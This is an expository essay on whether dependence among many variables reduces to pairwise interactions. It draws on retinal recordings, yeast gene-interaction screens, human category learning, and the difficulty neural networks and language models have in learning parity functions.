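### Ten cells in a salamander's retina

In *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population* (2006), Schneidman, Berry and colleagues asked how much of the joint activity of nerve cells can be explained by correlations between pairs alone. They recorded 40 ganglion cells, which carry the eye's output to the brain, in a salamander's retina while showing it films of natural scenes. They divided the recording into 20-millisecond windows and wrote 1 for each cell that fired in a window and 0 for each that stayed silent.

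Nine out of ten pairs of cells were nearly independent, with correlation coefficients between −0.02 and 0.1. But the group as a whole was far from independent. Ten of the 40 cells fired in the same window several times a minute, while independent cells with the same firing rates would do so about once every three weeks.

Many weak correlations between pairs might add up to this, or there might be separate rules for larger groups. To find out, Schneidman and colleagues used a pairwise maximum-entropy model, which is the most random distribution that matches how often each cell fires and how often each pair fires together. It has the form

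P(σ₁,…,σₙ) = (1/Z) exp( Σ hᵢσᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ )

Here σᵢ is +1 if cell i fires and −1 if it is silent, the second sum runs over all pairs, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For ten cells the model has 10 biases h and 45 couplings J, whereas specifying the probabilities of all 1,024 possible patterns takes 1,023 numbers.

*On the sufficiency of pairwise interactions in maximum entropy models* (Merchan and Nemenman, 2015) fits such a model with a standard method that starts from independent cells. The method takes one pair of cells and looks at the pair's state in each pattern. It multiplies the pattern's probability by the ratio of that state's measured frequency to its frequency in the model. This corrects the chosen pair but slightly disturbs the others, so the method cycles through the pairs until they all match the data.

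The success of the fit is a ratio of entropies. If S₁ is the entropy of the independent model, S₂ that of the pairwise model and S that of the real activity, the share explained by pairs is

(S₁ − S₂) / (S₁ − S)

Across 250 groups of ten cells, the share of the total correlation was about 90 per cent. Schneidman and colleagues found similar values with other films and in guinea pig retinas, and over 95 per cent in cultured cortical neurons.

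Computing S requires good estimates for every pattern, which limits the size of the group. An hour of recording contains 180,000 windows, which is plenty for the 1,024 patterns of ten cells but not for the roughly one million patterns of twenty. Schneidman and colleagues made direct estimates only for groups of up to 15 cells.

### High-order dependence without synergy

The remaining 10 per cent is dependence that pairs can't explain, but it doesn't measure synergy. The three opposed spins in the discussion of physics have synergistic information, and their pairwise tables explain all of it. A system can also have no synergistic information but still have dependence that pairs can't explain.

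Suppose three cells share an input that is active in 10 per cent of time windows. Given the input, the cells fire independently, each with probability 0.5 when it is active and 0.01 when it isn't. The three-way interaction defined by Jansma is then about −3.9, so the cells have a high-order interaction. But O-information is slightly positive, which means that redundancy outweighs synergy, because each cell's activity is evidence about the same input.

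| Three binary variables | Total correlation explained by pairs | O-information, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one fair bit | 100% | +1 |
| Three opposed spins | 100% | −0.17 |
| Cells with a shared input | 92.5% | +0.02 |
| XOR triple | 0% | −1 |

Shared input is common in nervous systems. *A Simple Mechanism for Beyond-Pairwise Correlations in Integrate-and-Fire Neurons* (Leen and Shea-Brown, 2015) studied model neurons that add up their input and fire when the total is large enough. A shared fluctuating input was enough to produce strong correlations that pairwise models miss. A high-order term in a recording could therefore come from shared input, without any rule about combinations of cells.

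The retinal cells' low firing rates limit how close they can come to pure parity. The cells fired between 0.3 and 4.5 times a second on average, so even the busiest was active in at most 9 per cent of windows. An observer who can't see one cell can assume it is silent and get the parity of the whole group right at least 91 per cent of the time. To hide the parity completely, the unseen cell would have to be equally likely to be active or silent, and no retinal cell comes close to that in windows this short.

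Schneidman and colleagues also found three "check cells" among the 40. The probability that a check cell fired was an almost perfectly linear function of the number of spikes from the other cells. A check cell gives a rough count of the group's activity, which an observer could also estimate from many other selections of cells. Despite the name, it works differently from the parity disk that protects a computer's data, because a parity bit would switch back and forth as the number of spikes went from one to two to three.

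### Does the fit survive in larger groups?

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham (2008), in *Pairwise maximum entropy models for studying large biological systems*, argued that a good fit in a small group is nearly inevitable. Let p be the average probability that a cell fires in a window. If N cells rarely fire, so that Np is well below 1, most windows contain no spikes or only one. Windows with two spikes are uncommon and those with three are rarer still. The total correlation then grows roughly as N(N−1)p², while the part that pairs miss grows as N(N−1)(N−2)p³. The share that pairs miss is therefore

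constant × (N−2)p

The pairwise model's error is zero for two cells and, in small groups, rises linearly as cells are added. This happens whatever the real distribution is, so a small error in a small group gives no information about large groups. Only groups much larger than 1/p can provide that information, where p is the probability that a cell fires in a given time window. For a cell that fires once a second, p is 0.02 in a 20-millisecond window, so 1/p is 50 cells. Shorter windows make the pairwise fit look better by reducing p, but they also make it less reasonable to ignore correlations between one window and the next.

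Roudi and colleagues concluded that most neural studies of the time were below the crossover. They also rejected a prediction by Schneidman and colleagues, whose data showed total correlation growing with the square of the number of cells. If this growth continued, total correlation would equal the entire independent entropy at about 200 cells. The entropy of N cells would be proportional to N(1 − N/200), which peaks at 100 cells and then falls. But observing another cell can't reduce the entropy of the group, so the trend can't continue past about 100 cells.

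Later recordings support part of this criticism. Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014), in *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, modelled up to 120 salamander neurons and found that with 40 or more, the pairwise terms need an additional global interaction. But they also argue that interactions are too strong to count as small disturbances even in groups of ten, which weakens the claim that the early fits were inevitable.

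Ganmor, Segev and Schneidman (2011), in *Sparse low-order interaction network underlies a highly correlated and learnable neural population*, found that the pairwise model misestimated the most common activity patterns in a group of 99 retinal cells responding to natural films, although it did well on rare ones. The model worked well for responses to white noise, which has no structure in space or time.

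Their alternative model uses the cells' long silences. The frequency of the all-silent pattern is the baseline. Comparing it with the frequency of the pattern in which only cell 1 fires gives that cell's bias. The pattern in which only cells 1 and 2 fire gives their coupling, after subtracting the two biases, and the same method gives terms for three or more cells. Ganmor and colleagues used only patterns that occurred often enough for reliable estimates. With a threshold of ten occurrences, the model had hundreds of terms for pairs and triplets, tens for groups of four, and one for a group of five. A version with 450 parameters was already more accurate than the full pairwise model, which has almost 5,000.

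Much of this high-order structure seems to come from the films, since it increased as the films became more correlated. The retina's own circuits also contribute. Ganmor and colleagues combined responses from different showings of the same film, which preserves only the correlations that the film causes, and most of the high-order terms for widely correlated films disappeared.

Among nearby cells, these terms were mostly negative, and the cells were silent together more often than a pairwise model predicts. The three cells with a shared input behave the same way, and are all silent in 88.6 per cent of windows, compared with 88.0 per cent in the best pairwise model. The retinal result is therefore compatible with redundancy and is not direct evidence of synergy.

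The method also can't find a term for a large group unless the exact pattern it needs keeps recurring. Its predictions for a separate hour of recording were within sampling error, so any missing terms had little effect on the patterns common enough to check.

### Parity rules that look pairwise

A pairwise fit doesn't prove that the underlying mechanism is pairwise. Merchan and Nemenman show this with networks made entirely of XOR gates. If a and b are two fair bits and c is their parity, then d, the parity of b and c, equals a, and e, the parity of b and d, equals c. Two of the three gates therefore produce copies, which a pairwise model describes perfectly.

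The pattern continues if each new bit is the parity of two existing, unequal bits. Twelve bits built this way from ten gates have a total correlation of 10 bits. Pairs explain 9 of them, the same 90 per cent as in the retina, although the network has no pairwise gates. Dense parity rules can also help redundancy-based criteria, because they create copies that an observer can read in several places.

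Merchan and Nemenman also simulated thousands of random networks of 10 to 22 spins, with noisy interactions among three or four spins at a time. They judged the pairwise fit quite good even in some of the worst cases, because the error almost never exceeded 0.3 bits per spin. The same fits look worse by Schneidman's ratio. In networks with four-spin interactions and an entropy of about 0.55 bits per spin, the pairwise error is 0.25 to 0.3 bits per spin out of a total correlation of 0.45, so pairs explain less than half of the dependence. When the entropy of these networks is 0.25 bits per spin, the error drops to about 0.04 and pairs explain around 95 per cent.

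Strong, dense interactions can thus make a network look as if it had only pairwise dependence, while sparse interactions leave more high-order dependence visible. Merchan and Nemenman left open whether this explains the results from real neurons.

### Deleting three genes at once

Geneticists study a related phenomenon called epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. For instance, two genes may do the same job, so a cell can safely lose either one but not both.

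Kuzmin, VanderSluis and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Genetic Interactions*, tested this in budding yeast with up to three genes. They crossed 182 strains that each carried two mutations with an array of 1,182 strains that each carried one, and used the size of the resulting colonies as a measure of fitness. If the fitness of normal yeast is 1 and mutations act independently, the fitness of a double mutant should be the product of the two single-mutant values. The two-gene score is the difference from this expectation:

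εᵢⱼ = fᵢⱼ − fᵢfⱼ

The three-gene score also subtracts the effects of the three pairs:

τᵢⱼₖ = fᵢⱼₖ − fᵢfⱼfₖ − εᵢⱼfₖ − εᵢₖfⱼ − εⱼₖfᵢ

They counted only negative interactions, where the colony grew less than expected, because these are easier to measure accurately.

| | Two genes | Three genes |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations tested | 410,399 | 195,666 |
| Negative interactions found | 9,363 | 3,196 |
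| Share of those tested | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Possible combinations in the genome | 18 million | 36 billion |
| Estimated negative interactions in the genome | about 600,000 | about 100 million |

Three-gene interactions were about 25 per cent weaker on average than two-gene interactions. About two-thirds of the three-gene interactions overlapped a two-gene interaction and made its effect worse. The remaining third connected genes that had shown no interaction in the two-gene controls.

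The genome-wide figure for three genes is an extrapolation from about 0.0006 per cent of all combinations (UMass Medical School, 2018). Kuzmin and colleagues chose their pairs deliberately, and 77 of the 151 pairs in the main set already had a weak or moderate negative interaction. They corrected for this by estimating separate rates for different types of pair, and they think the total is too low, if anything. In a detailed check of one pair, the screen missed about 40 per cent of real interactions, and about 20 per cent of those it reported were false.

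The scoring formula is another source of error. Chitra, Arnold and Raphael (2025), in *Resolving discrepancies between chimeric and multiplicative measures of higher-order epistasis*, call it "chimeric" because it predicts fitness by multiplying and then measures departures by subtracting. They recommend using ratios throughout:

fᵢⱼₖfᵢfⱼfₖ / (fᵢⱼfᵢₖfⱼₖ)

A ratio of 1 means no three-gene interaction. Suppose each single mutant has a fitness of 0.9 and each pair of mutations multiplies fitness by a further 0.7. Without a three-gene interaction, the triple mutant has a fitness of 0.9³ × 0.7³, or 0.25. The ratio is 1, but τ is +0.18, well above the screen's threshold of 0.08. If the triple mutant's fitness were only 0.15, the ratio would be 0.6, a strong negative interaction, but τ would still be slightly positive.

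Chitra and colleagues reanalysed this screen and a later one from the same group, and about 12 per cent of three-gene interactions changed sign. Switching from the original formula to the ratio formula added 746 negative interactions to the 2018 results and removed 177. Both formulas yield many three-gene interactions, but they differ on which genes interact.

### All five genes, or an odd number of them

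Most of these gene interactions need not resemble parity. Suppose a colony fails only if three genes are all missing, and each gene is independently missing half the time. The three genes together give 0.54 bits of information about failure, and any one alone gives 0.14. There is synergy, but each gene is also informative by itself, which would not be true under a parity rule.

*Genetic Interactions Involving Five or More Genes Contribute to a Complex Trait* (Taylor and Ehrenreich, 2014) reports five places in the yeast genome that together produce an unusual colony shape. At each place, deleting a particular gene made the shape disappear. If the shape requires particular versions at all five places, and offspring inherit each version half the time, one place alone still supplies about 16 per cent of the information that all five give about whether the shape appears.

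Taylor and Ehrenreich bred the yeast further and sequenced selected offspring. When a trait needs all five versions, every offspring with the trait has the required version at each place, so each place stands out when their sequences are compared. Under a parity rule, offspring with the trait would have either version equally often at every place, and the same comparison would find nothing.

### How too little data creates synergy

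Measurements can also exaggerate synergy. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, warn that estimating probabilities by simple counting almost inevitably causes serious bias when data are limited.

The bias can look like parity. In an extreme example, each of 1,000 samples contains 20 independent fair bits and the result of an unrelated coin toss. There are about a million possible bit patterns, so almost every recorded pattern occurs only once and appears to determine the coin exactly. Simple counting therefore gives nearly 1 bit of information between the 20 bits together and the coin, but only about 0.0007 bits between a single bit and the coin. This looks like almost pure synergy, although the true synergy is zero.

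Wibral and colleagues recommend comparing such estimates with estimates from surrogate data, in which the relationship of interest has been destroyed. The estimate for shuffled coin tosses would again be nearly 1 bit, which would expose the error. They also stress that neural signals have memory. If researchers leave the relevant past out of an analysis, they can infer influences that don't exist or get their direction wrong.

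### Gaussian models of brain signals

Signals from whole brain regions combine the activity of many neurons and vary continuously. Researchers can avoid estimating a complicated distribution by assuming that the signals are jointly Gaussian, so that their averages, variances and pairwise covariances determine everything else. This requires far less data, but it limits the kinds of synergy an analysis can find.

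A Gaussian model can't represent a parity rule. Let X and Y be independent signals centred on zero. Let Z be a third signal of the same kind that is positive when X and Y have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, with a size independent of both. X and Y together give 1 bit about Z, but neither gives any alone. All three covariances are zero, so a Gaussian analysis treats the signals as independent and finds no synergy.

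It can still find partial synergy. Suppose a region's signal is the sum of X, Y and some noise, all independent and equally strong. X and Y each give 0.29 bits about the sum, and together they give 0.79 bits. The synergy depends on how redundancy is measured, as it did for the AND gate. If redundancy is defined as the information the less informative source provides, it is 0.29 bits and the synergy is 0.50 bits. If redundancy is defined to be zero for independent sources, the synergy is 0.21 bits.

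The first rule also has the two-bit-copy problem, so it gives positive synergy even for two unconnected regions where each region's past predicts only its own future. A map of synergy across the brain therefore needs checking with more than one measure, and with surrogate data that preserve each region's memory but remove the connections between regions.

### What a search of pairs misses

Direct tests in neurons and yeast looked beyond pairs and found mostly mixed dependence. Pairwise dependence explains much of the activity of retinal cells, and most three-gene interactions build on two-gene ones. Neither set of tests found a clear case of near-pure parity over many parts, but the tests that could have found one covered only small groups of cells and a tiny fraction of gene combinations.

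Restricting a search to pairs would distort the record in a way that depends on how researchers collect the data. A deletion screen starts from one normal strain and leaves all other genes intact. A study of natural variation compares individuals whose other genes differ at random. Suppose each of three genes is missing independently in half of the individuals in such a study:

| Rule for three genes | Deleting one or two from a normal strain | Comparing one or two across varied individuals |
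|---|---|---|
| Harm only if all three are missing | No effect | Visible effect |
| Harm if an odd number are missing | Strong effects | No effect |

A screen that deletes at most two genes at a time would miss a backup system of three genes but would detect a parity rule, because one deletion would do harm and a second would undo it. Comparing pairs of genes across varied individuals would reveal the backup system but not the parity rule. Neural recordings resemble this second method, because researchers usually observe the other cells without holding them fixed. Pairwise correlations alone would therefore not reveal parity among neurons even if it were present.

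In the yeast screen, about a third of the 3,196 three-gene interactions, or roughly a thousand, did not appear in any two-gene control, so testing only pairs would have missed them. Testing every triple in the genome would take roughly 184,000 screens of the same size.

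## Can people and machines learn parity?

Like those geneticists, a mind looking for patterns in its experience faces far more combinations than it can check. A theory of shared concepts can leave out parity rules and still describe minds correctly if minds seldom find such rules, however many exist. But if minds find them readily, the theory omits concepts that people and machines have, and the natural abstraction hypothesis needs a different account of what minds converge on.

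### Sorting eight figures into two categories

In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins tested this on a small scale by asking people to sort eight figures into two categories of four. The figures differed in three features, such as shape, colour and size, each with two values. There are 70 ways to choose the four figures for one category, but these reduce to six types if we ignore which feature is which and which value is which.

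In Type I, a single feature determines the category. Type II is the XOR of two features. For example, black squares and white triangles of any size form one category, and white squares and black triangles form the other. Type VI is the parity of all three features. In Types III, IV and V, a single feature predicts the category for most objects.

The original study had only six subjects. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues repeated it with 120 students in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning* (1994). Each student learned two types, so 40 learned each type. They saw one figure at a time, chose a category and found out whether they were right. They stopped after going through all eight figures four times in a row without a mistake, or after 400 trials.

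| Type | What decides the category | Best accuracy using one feature | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One feature | 100% | 1.0% |
| II | XOR of two features | 50% | 3.2% |
| III | One feature, with exceptions | 75% | 6.1% |
| IV | Majority of the three features | 75% | 6.5% |
| V | One feature, with exceptions | 75% | 7.5% |
| VI | Parity of the three features | 50% | 14.3% |

The error rates look low because they are calculated over all 400 trials, with any trials left after a student finished counted as correct. They amount to about 13 mistakes per student for XOR, 24 to 30 for Types III to V, and 57 for three-feature parity.

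People found XOR the second easiest type to learn. If they learned by noticing which single features go with which category, it would have been as hard as three-feature parity and harder than Types III to V. Shepard and his colleagues suggested that people learn to attend to the two relevant features and ignore the third, whereas Types III to V require attention to all three. *Category learning in rhesus monkeys* recounts that they described this as choosing and applying rules, possibly with the help of words.

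The advantage depends on how people perceive the figures. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, gave 288 people the same tasks with "integral" features, which, like the brightness and saturation of a colour, are hard to perceive separately. With these features, XOR was harder than Types III to V. Bradley Love reported in 2002 that people also learned Type IV more easily than XOR when learning was incidental. So people learn a two-feature XOR readily when they are looking for a rule and already perceive the relevant features separately, but less readily when either condition is missing.

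Three-feature parity was much harder. In the first 16 trials, the students were wrong 49.8 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. All but four of the 40 eventually reached the standard, but they could have done so without a concept of parity, by memorizing the eight figures. The experiment included no new figures to test whether they had learned a rule. Nosofsky and colleagues note that stating the Type VI rule in terms of the features amounts to listing the figures. Someone who already has the idea of an odd number can state the rule more briefly, but the features themselves don't suggest that idea.

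### Why averages give no clue

Machine-learning theorists study a larger version of the task. A learner sees random strings of n bits, each labelled with the parity of the same hidden subset of its bits, and has to work out the subset. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, including the empty one.

Any two different parities are uncorrelated, as Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Suppose the label is the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3, and the learner predicts it using the parity of bits 1, 2 and 4. The prediction matches the label exactly when bits 3 and 4 are equal, which is half the time. A learner with two of the three bits right does no better than one with none right, so it can't improve its guess one bit at a time.

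Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query model to describe learners that rely on averages. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman, defines it as a model in which the learner asks how often a random labelled example has some property and receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance τ. The learner never sees individual examples. Averaging over roughly 1/τ² examples would give an equally accurate answer.

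In the simplest queries, the learner picks a function of the string with values between −1 and 1 and asks how strongly it correlates with the label. The squares of that function's correlations with all 2ⁿ parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than the tolerance τ. Zero is an acceptable answer for every other parity, so an answer of zero excludes at most 1/τ² candidates. The learner therefore needs roughly 2ⁿτ² queries, which is the figure *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives. With 100 bits and a tolerance of 0.001, each query excludes at most a million of the roughly 10³⁰ candidates, so the search takes about 10²⁴ queries.

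A more general theorem, which Blum and colleagues quote, covers every kind of statistical query. Its bound is weaker but still prohibitive. To do noticeably better than guessing on 100 bits, a learner needs at least 5 billion queries or a tolerance finer than one part in 5 billion.

These limits matter because engineers train neural networks with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the network's average error. It finds that direction by averaging over examples. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that gradient methods that use approximate averages are statistical query learners, so they can't learn arbitrary parities efficiently either.

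### What exact equations can do

A learner that can use individual examples finds the same problem easy, provided that the labels are never wrong. Let aᵢ be 1 if bit i belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it doesn't. Each labelled string then gives one linear equation modulo 2, as *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* explains. With three bits, the examples might be

110 has label 1, so a₁ + a₂ = 1

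011 has label 1, so a₂ + a₃ = 1

111 has label 0, so a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0

Subtracting the first equation from the third gives a₃ = −1, which is 1 modulo 2. The second equation then gives a₂ = 0, and the first gives a₁ = 1, so the hidden subset is bits 1 and 3. For 100 bits, about 102 random examples are enough on average, and a computer solves the equations almost instantly.

This method assumes that the label is a parity and finds which one. A learner without the idea of parity would have no reason to write down those equations.

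The method also fails when some labels are wrong. Solving the equations means adding many of them together, and Blum and colleagues show that the errors in the labels then combine in the same way as misread bits in a parity. With 100 bits, isolating one unknown typically means adding about 50 equations. If 10 per cent of the labels are wrong, the probability that the result is right is only seven in a million above one half.

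Blum and colleagues found a way to add fewer equations. They divide each string into blocks and add pairs of strings that agree on the last block, which makes that block all zeros. They then pair up the results in the same way to clear the next block, until only one block is left. With 100 bits in four blocks of 25, each final equation is the sum of eight examples and is right 58 per cent of the time, so a vote among many of them gives the answer. But one round needs about 134 million examples, and the work required still grows almost exponentially with the number of bits.

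A few hundred noisy examples contain enough information to identify the subset, because the true parity fits them better than any other. The difficulty is finding it without trying every subset. Barak and colleagues note that several cryptographic schemes depend on this being hard. No one has proved that it is, and *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) still lists it as an open question whether any method can find the subset in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of bits.

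### Short parities and a long plateau

The search is easier if the hidden subset is small. There are 19,600 ways to choose 3 bits out of 50, compared with 126 trillion ways to choose 25. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of neural network on such "sparse" parities, with subsets of 2, 3 or 4 bits in strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits. Every design they tried could solve these problems within 100,000 training steps, although some runs failed and a few designs needed larger batches of examples.

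For most designs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. A random search could also produce this pattern, but some runs would then succeed early, and none of a million did. How long a network took to learn depended mostly on its starting weights, and much less on which examples it was trained on. Barak and colleagues conclude that the network makes steady progress throughout the plateau, although this progress doesn't show in its error rate.

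The progress is possible because a unit in the network typically starts out responding to a weighted count of its inputs, much like a majority vote, and a majority has a slight correlation with many parities. Take a 31-bit string whose label is the parity of four of its bits. The adjustment to the weight on any bit depends on the label multiplied by that bit, with both written as +1 or −1. If the bit is one of the four, it cancels out and the product is the parity of the other three; otherwise, the product is the parity of five bits. The majority of 31 bits has a correlation of about 0.005 in magnitude with the parity of any three of them, and about 0.0006 with the parity of any five. The weights on the four bits therefore get slightly larger adjustments, and training gradually amplifies the difference.

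Detecting a difference that small requires averaging over roughly 50,000 examples. The difference shrinks quickly as the subset grows, and Barak and colleagues found that training times on larger problems were worse than the small ones had suggested. Gradient descent can thus discover a parity of a few bits without help, but this mechanism would not let it discover a parity of 50 bits.

### XORs inside language models

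In 2024, the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* provided some unexpected evidence on whether large language models keep track of XORs they have no obvious use for. Its author had expected that they wouldn't. Each input to LLaMA-2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters, was a statement such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", with either "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front. Two features were whether the input began with "Alice" and whether it contained the word "not".

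The author then fitted linear probes to the model's internal activations. A linear probe adds up the activations with fitted weights and checks whether the total passes a threshold. It can't compute the XOR of two features from those features alone, and if all four combinations are equally common, it gets at most 75 per cent of cases right. Yet probes for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" were almost perfectly accurate, as were probes for every other XOR tested. The model must already have combined the features in some way.

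The model may have represented the XOR only as a side effect. One commenter suggested interference, in which a model that computes many features with shared machinery represents each one slightly differently when another is present, and a probe can pick up the difference. Another ran a toy experiment with random networks and found that XORs appeared by accident when the inputs contained many copies of each feature, but not when they contained only one. The post's author gave the most weight to a related idea, that the probe combines weak signals from many other features the model uses. Pure chance is unlikely, because when the author shuffled the model's weights, the probe for this XOR no longer beat 75 per cent.

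The result may not hold for all models. One commenter tried a similar test on a different model and reached over 90 per cent accuracy for the separate features but at most 75 per cent for their XOR. Another tested Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, and got above 75 per cent only in the last layer, at step 16,000 of training. Even in LLaMA-2-13B, the XOR accounted for much less of the variation in activations than either feature did.

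A model with 1,000 features would have 499,500 XORs of pairs, but about 10³⁰¹ XORs of all sizes, too many for it to hold. One commenter expected accidental XORs to become rarer as they involve more features. In these experiments, the researcher chose the features and gave the probe the right answers. The probes therefore show that someone who knows which XOR to look for can find it in the model, but not that the XOR is one of the model's concepts or that the model ever uses it.

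### Parity with the working shown

Language models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. For parity, the natural steps are running totals: the parity of the first two bits, then of the first three, and so on. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the parity of strings of 8 to 256 bits, and varied how much of the working the networks saw.

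| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Final answer only, with or without blank filler before it | 66% for 8 bits, 50% for longer strings |
| Correct running parity at every position, but nothing written out | At least 99.7% in 15 of 18 runs, 50% in the other three |
| Running parity written out | 100% at every length |
| Running parity written out, then erased before the answer | 49% to 51% |

The answer-only result for 8 bits is striking because there are only 256 such strings and each network saw every one about 6,000 times. More training may not help with longer strings. On a related task whose answer is also a parity, He and colleagues kept training for 120,000 steps, and accuracy stayed between 46 and 51 per cent.

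Like the answer-only networks, the networks in the table's second row had to compute the parity in a single pass, and most succeeded. The answer-only networks were therefore able to compute the parity but failed to learn it. The early positions probably helped the second-row networks by giving them short parities to start on. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) likewise proves that a transformer with suitable weights can work out parities of up to half the bits step by step, but that doesn't mean training will find those weights.

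Intermediate steps make parity easier to learn because they replace one enormous search with many small ones. Suppose the hidden subset contains 50 of 100 bits, which allows about 10²⁹ possible subsets. If a teacher supplies the running parity of the subset, each new value is the XOR of two bits the learner can already see. By the last of the 49 steps, 148 bits are visible, which make 10,878 pairs, so the learner checks fewer than 540,000 pairs in total. The learner can find the right pair at each step by averaging over examples how often each pair's XOR matches the supplied value. If 10 per cent of the values for a step are wrong, the right pair still matches 90 per cent of the time, while any other pair matches only about half the time.

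Several recent results support this reasoning. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) observes that revealing one intermediate bit turns a three-bit parity into a two-bit one, which a network can learn from a number of examples roughly proportional to the string's length. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a favourable bound for learning the parity of a whole string with written steps, and finds a much worse bound without them. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) describes noisy parity as tractable with the steps, though researchers believe it is hard to learn from final answers alone.

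A learner that is shown the intermediate steps can later do without them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) divides a parity of four hidden bits into three XORs, one for each of two pairs and one to combine the results. Training begins with these steps written out and gradually replaces them with blanks, so that the network learns to do them internally. Afterwards it can give the parity directly, and someone who didn't see the training may think it learned to do so without help.

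But the steps also reveal which bits are in the subset, and only someone who already knows that can write them out. These results are therefore about teaching a parity rather than discovering one. When a network had to discover a parity by gradient descent, it managed a few bits at most. Similarly, people found XOR quickly when its two features were easy to perceive separately. A long parity could therefore become a shared concept if one mind found or designed it and taught it to others, but there is little reason to expect many minds to arrive at it independently.

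A learner who knows the rule must still apply it reliably. He and colleagues also gave Qwen3 models, a family of open language models, a coin-flipping problem in words, where each step either turns the coin over or leaves it alone. With up to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) for written reasoning, the 14-billion-parameter model was right 99 per cent of the time after four steps but only 51 per cent after sixteen. The 32-billion-parameter model improved from 64 to 91 per cent over the same range. Since the scores don't consistently fall as the number of steps grows, something else must have affected them. They also don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do. When He and colleagues replaced the written reasoning with filler, every model was right about half the time.
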